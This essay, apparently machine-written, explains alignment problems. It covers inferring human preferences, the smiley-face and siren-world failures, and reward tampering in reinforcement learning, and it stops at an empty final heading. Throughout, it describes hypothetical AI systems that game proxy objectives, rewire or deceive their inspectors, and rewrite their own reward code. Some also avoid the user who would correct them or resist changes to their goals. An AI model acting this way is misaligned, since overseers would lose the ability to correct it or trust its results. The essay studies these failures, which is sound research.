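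Suppose a structure keeps its surroundings warm, and disorder also increases around it. Suppose too that a thousand structures would increase disorder equally well, but only four would provide warmth equally well. A chooser would pick this structure with probability 0.001 if the goal were disorder and 0.25 if it were warmth. If both goals were equally plausible beforehand, warmth is now 250 times as likely as disorder to be the goal. This fits the ordinary view that a thing doesn't want disorder merely because disorder increases around it.

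A third candidate goal, that this very structure should exist, causes trouble. Someone with that goal would choose the structure with probability 1. If all three goals start out equally plausible, this one ends up with a probability of about 80%, and the structure's preference is satisfied just because it exists, as with the stone. Only the prior, P(u), can prevent this. Oesterheld suggests a prior that makes a goal less probable the longer its description.

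Such a prior may not be enough. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. For a random pattern of n black or white cells, the goal that this pattern should exist takes n bits to describe, plus some number k to say where the pattern is and that it should exist. This goal has a prior of 2^−(n+k), and a chooser who has it picks the pattern with certainty. A chooser who wants nothing in particular has a goal with a very short description, but would pick this pattern with probability only 2^−n. Given the pattern, the odds that its chooser wanted it rather than nothing in particular are therefore roughly 2^−k to 1, however large the pattern is. Every pattern gets a small probability of wanting to be exactly as it is, and the total includes every pattern in the world.

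Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate his formula's comparison between histories. This is hard to check because the formula is impossible to compute. He also acknowledges that it leaves much to judgment. The prior is subjective, P(str | u) depends on a theory of rational choice that decision theorists still dispute, and the formula doesn't specify how to put different beings' utilities on a common scale.

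### Four ways to explain Nora's breakfast

Counting only human preferences would exclude the patterns and the stones, but the machine would still have to find out what each human wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this.

"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" models a person as two components. The reward function R specifies what is good for the person. The planner p, which contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias, turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces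 that policy. So no amount of observed behaviour rules out any reward function.

Nora drinks tea on weekdays and coffee on Sundays. Four different people could do this:

| Nora is | Weekday: tea, coffee | Sunday: tea, coffee | How she chooses | Best weekday drink for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest score | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lowest score | Coffee |
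| Without preferences | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed routine | Either |
| Rushed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes whatever is quick on weekdays, the highest score on Sundays | Coffee |

Most people would guess that Nora is rushed, in which case a helpful machine would make her coffee on weekdays. If she is rational, that would be a mistake. If she is anti-rational, the machine should also replace her Sunday coffee with tea.

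Watching her for longer won't help, since all four Noras do the same thing every day. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records will fail at least half the time in at least one of them. This is because its probabilities of picking the right action in each world add up to at most 1.

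Asking Nora what she wants helps only if we assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Her answer is one more action, and an anti-rational Nora would presumably choose the answer that served her worst. We also don't know her beliefs. She might drink tea on weekdays because she thinks there's no coffee left. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results in economics and machine learning showing that choices don't determine rewards and beliefs together without further restrictions.

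When several theories fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program also yields the policy with one more step, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first three readings of Nora come almost directly from her policy, so they are about as simple as a reading can be. For instance, the rational reading scores whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0.

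The rushed reading contains extra information, such as how much haste it takes to make her give up coffee. A full account of a real person has to include far more of these details. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even the correct account has an alternative of about the same length, which reverses both the preferences and the way the person acts on them.

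Their proof covers the simplicity of the degenerate readings and the reversed rival. It assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, since a contrived language could make any chosen answer short. They also argue that the sensible reading is longer, but they call this a conjecture. The conjecture is plausible because people have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

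### What a maximiser does with a loose test

A loose definition does little harm unless something has a reason to look for its odd cases, as a machine does when its score depends on the definition.

If anything that behaves as though it had a goal counts as having preferences, then even a broken thermostat has satisfied preferences, and a machine rewarded for satisfying preferences could fill the world with similarly simple objects. The machine could also interpret everyone as perfectly rational, and therefore already satisfied, if it may use any interpretation of people's preferences that fits their behaviour.

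A vague statement of what somebody wants can also lead to a degenerate outcome, because it can be satisfied in ways the person didn't intend. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. They ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to have it for later, and whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. If legal rights were enough, a machine that had to give a million mice their cheese might print certificates of ownership because that was easier than delivering the cheese.

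A loose test of satisfaction rewards delusion. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, changes his formula so that it scores how far an agent a believes its preferences fulfilled:

H = Σ P(u | a) × E[u(h) | a], summed over all u

The new term E[u(h) | a] estimates how well the world is going by the standard u, based on the agent's physical state, including its memories. In Oesterheld's example, Anna's main goal is to preserve the environment, and her memories come from reports, experts and a visit to the Arctic. If those memories indicate that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy. A machine could raise her score by giving her false reports that the environment is doing well.

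The formula partly protects against this. If false reports were common in the worlds where people with Anna's memories exist, her memories would be poor evidence and the score would fall again. But that protection comes from treating Anna as a perfect reasoner, which Oesterheld admits people aren't. A driver whose information implies a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash next year may sincerely believe the chance is 0.0001%. A more realistic formula would use what people actually believe, but then the machine would get full credit for anything it could make Anna believe.

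### Wants that depend on the question

The theorem treats a person as having one reward function, even if nobody can find it. Psychologists have evidence that this is too simple. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A nurse whose colleague asks her to cover a night shift may want to sleep, need the overtime, think of herself as someone who helps, and value time with her family. These preferences also change over time. People often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards when both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach.

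Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But when players were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one.

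The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They tested thirteen possible explanations, including that people behaved oddly because psychologists ran the experiments, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually got rid of them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The results don't show whether those markets helped people discover what they had wanted all along or trained them to be consistent.

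Moral preferences can also reverse depending on how people are asked about them. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025), people compared cancer programmes, one more effective and the other with less suffering. In the first two of three studies, people gave more weight to effectiveness when they had to name the survival figure that would make two programmes equally ethical than when they chose between them or rated them. In the third, they gave it more weight when they judged the two programmes side by side than when they judged them one after the other. A machine that allocated a health budget could therefore get different instructions from the same public by changing the form of the question. If one set of instructions were easier to satisfy, the machine would have an incentive to ask the question that produced it.

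Still, some preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Hardly anyone's wish to avoid torture depends on how a survey is worded. The two casino bets were equally good on average, and Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. But a machine that reshaped the world would have to ask about many things people have never had to compare.

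### Can ordinary judgement do the job?

People constantly work out what others want without a theory of rationality, and they often agree. Nora's sister would know at once that Nora was in a hurry. A theorem implying that this is impossible may therefore seem to contain a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as well. Since people reach similar judgements, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

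Researchers have proposed several assumptions for inferring preferences from behaviour. One approach starts with tasks where the goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that assumed drivers don't want to hit obstacles and used this to estimate how skilled a driver was. Another common assumption is that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the pattern of their mistakes reveals how much they care. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that the choice of assumption greatly affects what we can infer. If we assume only that a learner's average shortfall eventually vanishes, we can recover the learner's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing else. The stronger assumption about mistakes lets us estimate the whole reward function with bounded error.

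In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which they think may succeed where simplicity fails. This assumption would count strongly against the anti-rational Nora, who takes the trouble to find the worst option every morning, and it makes the rushed Nora easy to understand. They also note that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of words like "helpful" from human writing, so a designer may not have to write down every shared assumption.

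Ordinary judgement works well for Nora, but it is less reliable where people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Ordinary judgement also developed among people dealing with other people. Nora's sister has never dealt with minds that want only fourteen stars, or with people whose wants a machine has rewritten overnight. A machine that maximised satisfied preferences would have reason to produce both.

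## How does this differ from the smiley-face problem?

A designer who can't infer what people want from their choices might instead train a machine to recognise when people are happy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed this in a 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He thought laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots were hopelessly ambiguous, and wanted to give machines good motives instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that they were rewarded for human happiness and penalised for unhappiness.

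In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft chapter on the risks of AI. A neural network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this network as its values would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard objected by email that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and that molecular smileys wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page about the dispute, Hibbard (2006) also called the scenario a contradiction, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

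### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's emailed objection on 6 June 2006, under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*. He argued that Hibbard was picturing a machine that reads its code and hands it back if it is wrong, but "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never see one to mark as a mistake. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns are far outweighed by a vast number of smileys.

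In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. A machine can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but to classify a new picture as a smile it needs a rule, and many rules fit the examples it learned from. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image halves the number of rules that fit, so after a million, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) remain.

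Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The machine could learn a rule that fits these pictures and accepts molecular smileys, or one that fits them and rejects molecular smileys, depending on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story, possibly untrue, about a US Army network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs correctly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

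The right answer also depends on what the classification is for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Because Hibbard knows what he wants his machine to do, he finds it obvious that a molecular smiley doesn't count as a smile.

Yudkowsky had already made this argument by email in 2006, and Hibbard's best reply was an email of 15 June that year. Hibbard accepted that the machine must classify things as people do, not just tell them apart. But he argued that people rely on each other to classify things in the same way, and manage to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to agree wherever people have a consensus, and nobody thinks that a molecular smiley is a human being. He had also given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed one process that learns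 to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and another that learns how to produce it.

Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. The machine could now mass-produce whatever it classified as an agreeing programmer, and have these objects approve of something plentiful, such as hydrogen atoms.

Hibbard was right that a machine can learn a human concept well enough for ordinary use, but an optimiser searches for the cases where the learned concept is wrong. If a smile detector wrongly classifies one design in a million as a smile, a machine that can test a billion designs will find about a thousand of these errors, and can then build whichever design uses the least matter.

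### Painted smiles, forced smiles and real contentment

Yudkowsky added that even a perfect smile detector wouldn't make the machine safe. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it had advanced nanotechnology, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying the faces.

In the smiley-face problem, both the painted smiles and the forced ones leave people dissatisfied, or leave no people at all. A preference-satisfaction objective can have degenerate optima even if the machine measures satisfaction perfectly. The table shows how each case would score under four objectives, the last two of which perfectly measure whether people get what they want.

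| What the machine makes | Fallible smile detector | Perfect smile detector | Outcome version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular smileys | High | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| People with faces wired to smile | High | High | Low | Low |
| People altered to be truly content | High, if they smile | High, if they smile | High | Low |

A better detector rules out the molecular smileys, and scoring what people want instead of how they look rules out the wired faces. Neither change rules out altering people, because the altered people really do have what they want. Hibbard's argument that a superintelligence would recognise happiness better than we do doesn't help here, because the machine has correctly recognised the altered people's happiness.

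Under Hibbard's later safeguards, a machine could still earn a perfect score by editing everyone into permanent contentment. He proposed counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would have no reason to kill unhappy people. He also proposed combining scores by a method such as averaging, so that it wouldn't gain by increasing the population, including by adding small minds. The machine would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness and predict each person's long-term happiness.

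In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) count a desire as satisfied only if the desired thing happens. They still expect a powerful machine to satisfy desires better by rewiring people to be fully satisfied while lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for people as they are. One reason is that people's preferences are incoherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea will always prefer another drink to the one they have. Another reason is that people want incompatible things, such as to win the same race. No arrangement of the world can satisfy all these preferences, but the machine can replace them with ones it can satisfy.

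The two problems are less separate if we treat satisfaction as a proxy for a good life. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, and "satisfy everyone's preferences" specifies much less than that.

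On this view, both failures come from an objective that leaves out something we care about, but they need different remedies. Better measurement helps with the smileys because the machine misclassifies them as happy people. It doesn't help with the altered people, because we object to how they became content, and a contentment score doesn't measure that.

### Siren worlds

Some failures combine a mistaken judgement with a change in the person who makes it. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) imagines an evil superintelligence that is allowed only to design future worlds. People inspect each design, and the ones they approve become real. The superintelligence would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspector but contains terrible suffering. A future world is far more complicated than any inspection could cover, so the suffering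 would be easy to hide.

If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection may find one even without an evil designer. Armstrong allows that good worlds may be more common than siren worlds, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery. But the search would also find "marketing worlds", which hide nothing and may still be terrible, because every feature exists to impress the inspector. People in a good world don't constantly display their happiness to observers. Armstrong compares a superintelligence that looks after independent, happy people with one that controls humanlike puppets. The second can probably score higher on any scale an outside observer uses.

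A siren world resembles a painted smile in that the inspector is wrong about what it contains. The inspector may also change. Armstrong describes looking into such a world and seeming to learn what he values, as confirmation replaces each doubt. His approval would then be sincere, like the contentment of the altered people. But the machine needs only the inspector's approval, so the people who will live in the world may be miserable.

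The risk depends on how many possible worlds the machine compares. Suppose one possible world in a trillion is good, and one in a quadrillion is a marketing world, which scores higher than any good one. If the machine picks the best of a trillion random worlds, the chance of getting a marketing world is about 0.1%. If it picks the best of ten quadrillion, it will almost certainly get one. If it instead takes the first acceptable world it finds, the chance stays at about 0.1%, however many worlds there are.

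Armstrong also suggests searching only among realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future give about 33 million possible worlds, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. The approach fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on a machine that itself optimises for passing inspection.

### Would the machine know that people objected?

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) extended Hibbard's charge of contradiction to machines that rewire people. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains so that they were happiest sitting in bottles. Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it often has to stop reasoning early. If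 its makers protested that its plan violated their intentions, it should suspect a mistake. Loosemore argues that the scenario works only if the machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which prevents it from doubting its own conclusions.

A reader's reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denies that Yudkowsky assumes this. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine would understand the protests and update its beliefs, but it would still put everyone on the drip, because evidence that people don't want the drip isn't evidence that it scores badly on the machine's objective.

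Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier form of the objection in 2013, summing up his answer as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values, but argued that an earlier machine might be able to program a more intelligent successor before it understood those values itself. The programmers can tell the first machine to adopt good values once it understands them, but they still have to write that instruction in code without the superintelligence's help.

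Loosemore's more practical proposal was to add code that checks the machine's plans against what its makers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned in 2011 that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he blames an unstated assumption that efficiency outranks every other directive. He thinks giving efficiency a lower priority would solve the problem.

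Yudkowsky's warning applies if the programmers' satisfaction is a score to maximise. The check is then itself an objective that rewards satisfying preferences, and the machine can meet it by changing the programmers. Loosemore's reply works if the machine needs permission before every action, because it would have to ask before rewiring the programmers, and they would refuse. But the machine would also have to describe its plans fairly. If it chose whatever description was most likely to get approval, the programmers would be in the same position as Armstrong's inspector.

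### Do language models weaken the argument?

Loosemore expected safer machines to spread their knowledge and motives over many weak constraints, as he thought human brains do, instead of storing them as explicit statements. Language models are closer to this design than to the logical machines he criticised. They also handle human concepts far better than the systems Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about in 2006.

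Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett distinguished a machine's understanding of human values from a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones, since a machine could understand our values and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett thought it was close to providing a usable function of this kind, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

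Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below Barnett's post that he had never expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human judgements. The hard part, in his view, is getting human values into a machine's preferences. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't solve the main problem. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the essay was about the preferences a machine must have, not its ability to predict.

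Some evidence supports Barnett's reading of the history. He quotes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early.

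In the same discussion, Bensinger argued that getting a machine to pursue human values is harder than getting it to understand them, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A machine needs accurate beliefs about chemistry to be an excellent chemist, but it may not need to value human welfare.

One commenter objected that if half of the training examples reward good behaviour, bad behaviour lowers the machine's score just as false beliefs do. Bensinger replied with the example of a machine trained to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds for now will serve that goal. It will behave like a machine with the intended goal, so training won't correct it. The commenter answered that feedback becomes more detailed as a machine learns, and that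 engineters control all of it. Such feedback would correct any wrong goal that shows up in the machine's behaviour during training, but the goal in Bensinger's example doesn't show up there.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that the model's good behaviour generalises well, as a person's would. In an example from *Alignment is proven tractable*, a child asks a model how to find the farm where their dog has gone. The model infers that the dog has probably died and tells the child to ask their parents. The essay calls the problem tractable but not solved. Garriga-Alonso went further in late 2025, observing in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models were still nice and somewhat naive even as developers kept increasing the pressure to optimise proxies through reinforcement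 learning. On the classic account, this pressure should give AI systems values that people don't share.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT says nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but then does so itself. This shows that a model can state a value correctly and fail to act on it. People do that too, so this failure doesn't show how far a model's aims differ from ours.

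Another commenter under Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about our preferences, but doubted that more powerful ones would do so robustly. To be robust, they would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their safety training.

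A model that understands people perfectly and faithfully pursues the outcome version of the objective may still alter the people. Its understanding helps only if the designers use it to choose a different objective.

They could, for instance, have the machine maximise a language model's rating of how good each outcome is, and that rating could depend on how people came to be content. But the language model would be in the inspector's position, and a powerful search might find a marketing world that the model rated above any good one.

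Small gaps in an AI's values could also matter. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, describes a hypothetical superintelligence with almost every human value but no preference for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this outcome, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could probably stop the machine before it went that far.

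## How does this relate to reward tampering?

A machine that rewires people to be content has changed the standard used to score it. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the standard is code instead of a person. A machine trained by reinforcement learning usually gets its reward from a program on a nearby computer, and a capable enough machine might rewrite that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, analyzes which designs would give a machine a reason to do so. The analysis covers machines that pursue reward, and whether training produces such machines is a separate question.

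Everitt and colleagues distinguish observed reward, the number the machine receives, from intended reward, the number it would receive if its reward function matched the task. Tampering weakens the link between the two. A machine can tamper with the reward function by changing its code or the feedback that trains it. For example, a machine that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. A machine can also feed false information to an unchanged reward function. A self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver could use it to appear to have reached its destination without driving there.

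Exploiting a badly chosen reward function doesn't count as tampering. For example, a machine that makes molecular smileys because its detector accepts them hasn't changed the detector. Changing people is closer to tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes. If they do, and their task is to serve useful content, this would be a present-day case of tampering.

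### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each design in a small grid, where a machine pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is a parameter that can be +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond should be +1 and Θ_rock should be −1, but they start with the opposite values. If the machine passes the user, the user corrects both. The grid also has one tile for each parameter, and stepping on a tile flips its parameter. These tiles represent the machine's access to its own code.

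Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table gives the reward per step once the machine has finished moving things.

| Design | What it does about the parameters | What it gathers | Reward by the function it ends with | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by its present function and foresees later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
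| Judges by its present function and ignores later changes | Lets the user correct them | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learns the intended function directly | Goes to the user first | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard machine adds up whatever reward it will receive, so it gains by making everything count in its favour. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy while designing the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine predicts where each plan would lead, then scores those future states with the reward function it has now. If Θₜ is the reward function at step t and k is the present step, the objective changes from

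Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ), summed over future steps t

The first sum has the same form as the real-time objective that favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, with the machine's code in place of Bob's mind. Under the second sum, the machine gains nothing by stepping on the diamond tile, because its present reward function would still deduct a point for the diamond.

The machine's next action depends on whether it foresees that a different function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because after a correction it would push the rocks back out, which scores badly by its present function. For the user, this is worse than what the standard machine does, since that machine at least brings in the diamond.

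A machine that ignores later changes makes its plans as if it will follow them to the end. The user stands on the short route out of the machine's starting corner. The machine has no reason to take a longer route, so it reaches the user, who corrects it, and then gathers the diamond. It also has no reason to look for the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would presumably keep gathering rocks.

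*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a chess example to illustrate a drawback of ignoring later changes. A machine plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets one command set its utility to 1 for ever, whatever happens on the board. If the machine judges the future by the goal it will have then, entering the command is optimal, because no plan can score more than 1 at every step. If it judges by its present goal and foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win, it won't enter it. If it judges by its present goal but ignores this effect, it is indifferent to entering the command, and might do so by accident or damage its own circuits.

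So the feature that lets a user correct the machine also means that the machine doesn't protect its own goal from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the goal matters more than letting the user change it.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that a machine that judges its actions by its present utility function won't rewrite that function, provided it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later removed the strict-gain condition for machines that foresee the effects of modifying themselves, and showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. But such a machine also resists its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal. If they intended its goal to change as it learned, it would have an incentive to stop learning.

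### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues reach these results using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. However capable a machine is, it can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a chain exists, the machine may have no reason to influence that thing.

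The standard machine's action affects its reward function, which directly affects the reward. For the machine that foresees changes, the chain of effects is longer: its action affects the next reward function, which affects the machine's next action, then the state of the world, and finally the reward. Ignoring later changes breaks this second chain because the machine plans as if its next action didn't depend on the next reward function.

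Other causal chains could still give the machine a reason to tamper, so the results depend on three assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the machine's own actions. If other machines could read the reward function's code, the machine might change that code to convince them that it would cooperate.

Another assumption is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, a machine that foresees changes to its reward function might alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The last assumption is that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not its own later form. Only these two assumptions are needed for the machine that ignores later changes, since it can be built to plan as if it would never see its later reward functions.

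### Learning what the user intended

A machine that judges everything by its current function has little reason to find out whether that function is right. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1. Under the drone's current function, which reflects this uncertainty, delivery to either place is worth 0.5, so finding out first only loses 0.1. If the drone instead judges by the function it will have once it knows where you are, finding out and then delivering is worth 0.9.

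But judging by a later function also led the standard machine to flip the tile. A safe learner has to let facts change its goal without choosing that goal through its own actions.

The direct learner in the table treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Flipping a tile gives the learner no information about what the user wants, so it gains nothing from flipping one. The learner would influence the evidence only to make it more informative. That can still be harmful, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a machine that forcefully interrogates the user.

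Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property such a learner needs. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ

where R is a reward function and h is the full record of what the machine did and observed. The environment settles how likely each reward function is, and the record only helps the machine work out which environment it is in.

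Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will ask one parent and adopt the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, and scores 10 against 1 for medicine. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. They call this process riggable.

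A machine with a riggable process may choose an action that is sure to score worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point. A banker then scores 9 after asking the mother and 10 after asking the father, and a doctor scores 0 after asking the mother and 1 after asking the father. Asking the father is better for either career. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1, so the child asks the mother.

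Stopping the machine from making one reward function more likely isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play chess as White and be rewarded if White wins, or play as Black and be rewarded if Black wins. Before the toss, the machine can swap the two rewards but not the sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. The machine will still make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

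The same concern applies to learning from people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares two approaches. In reward modelling, people's feedback trains a model that then gives the machine its reward, so the machine's actions can affect its reward by affecting the feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the reward by watching the person, whose behaviour is evidence of the reward but doesn't determine it.

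Direct learning depends on the designer's account of how evidence relates to intentions. The machine can't check that account because it never observes the intended reward, as Nora's breakfast illustrated. If the account is wrong, the machine might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

A counterfactual learner avoids having to specify that account. It predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then optimizes that function. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. The machine predicts that the user would then have corrected the parameters, so it gathers the diamond. This works if the machine can learn how corrections come about, and if they come about the same way in the imagined and real cases. The machine may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

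### The delusion box

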